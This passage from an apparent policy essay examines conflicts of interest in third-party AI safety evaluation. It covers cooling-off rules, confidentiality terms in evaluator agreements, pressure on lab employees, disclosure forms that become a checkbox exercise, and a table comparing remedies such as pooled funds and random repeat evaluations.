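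Labs also keep hiring outside experts. Hashim reports that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, philosophy or political science, and that inside access may attract people even more than pay. OpenAI recently made Dean Ball its head of strategic futures, less than six months after he contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that recommends cooling-off periods. Ball was a policy writer and not an auditor, so the proposed rule would not have applied to him, but his move shows how quickly an outside expert can join a lab.

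A long cooling-off period might make this worse, because people who expect to work for a lab one day would avoid evaluation. A shorter ban for the people who write the conclusions, with disclosure for everyone else, would drive away fewer experts.

Bak-Coleman cites a similar compromise from medicine. Under the rules of two American heart associations, an expert with ties to a competing company may join the discussion of a treatment but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. If the same rule applied to Anthropic, Accenture's staff could attack the models and supply evidence, but an evaluator with no other business with the company would write the verdict.

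### Cost and secrecy

More independent evaluation usually costs more. Rotating evaluators have to learn each lab's systems again, and repeated tests cost money without producing news. These costs are small for companies that invest tens of billions of dollars a year, but a rule that applied equally to small developers could keep them out of the market. Applying the rule only above a threshold for computing or capital spending would avoid most of that problem.

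Secrecy is the harder objection to answer, because some secrecy is legitimate. SecureBio withholds material that could help someone build a biological weapon, and labs have real trade secrets. It is difficult to write a rule that protects both without letting a lab hide an embarrassing finding.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is one attempt to weaken this link. As Mowshowitz describes it, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce is under a tighter limit and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses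 only internally.

The rules on conversations may matter most. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not pre-approved, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

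Employees also have reason to be careful. OpenAI dismissed three of them in October 2026 for what it described as violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two told the press they believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a colleague who hears about the dismissals may tell evaluators less. Rules that protect only evaluators from retaliation, such as those in the Forum's letter, would not protect that colleague.

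### When disclosure becomes a ritual

An evaluator can complete every line of a form without telling readers anything useful. METR, for example, truthfully answered "No" to a question about simultaneous employment, but the question was too narrow. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals follow is about one page. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

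Under such a system, a lab could protect itself from blame after an accident by pointing to an independent assessment and a completed checklist, even if the assessor had spent four days on a narrow question. A legal defence like the one in SB 813 would make that protection more valuable.

The best protection is probably to have a second team repeat a random sample of evaluations, including reading the transcripts and choosing the headline. The lab would need to keep each tested version of its model available. Unlike most of the other remedies, this would catch exaggeration as well as leniency. An evaluator that expected a second team to read the same transcripts would have reason to report how many attempts a success took and how strongly the instructions encouraged it.

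The table sets each remedy against the incentives it would change.

| Remedy | Pressure to please the lab | Pressure towards alarm | Adopted so far | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties and access (AEF-1) | Slightly weaker, because readers can discount findings | Slightly weaker, if it covers donors and products | METR, SecureBio, Transluce | Narrow questions and no effect on future access |
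| Reporting standards (STREAM) | Harder to omit unwelcome details | Harder to omit reassuring context | Partly, in labs' reports | Covers only chemistry and biology |
| Limits on ties | Weaker for contracts and jobs | Weaker only if they cover security products | Some evaluators' own policies | Excludes scarce experts or overlooks a parent company |
| Pooled fund | Much weaker for fees, unchanged for access | Unchanged, or stronger if urgent threats attract more money | No lab | Labs withhold money or influence the managers |
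| Assignment by a regulator or board | Much weaker, if the law also guarantees access | Mostly unchanged | No jurisdiction, apparently | Too few evaluators, or a board close to industry |
| Public evaluators | No fees, but continued need for access | Budgets may reward finding threats | UK and US | Political interference and no power over releases |
| Random repeat evaluations | Weaker, because leniency is easier to detect | Weaker, because exaggeration is easier to detect | No regular programme | Cost, or labs do not preserve the tested model |
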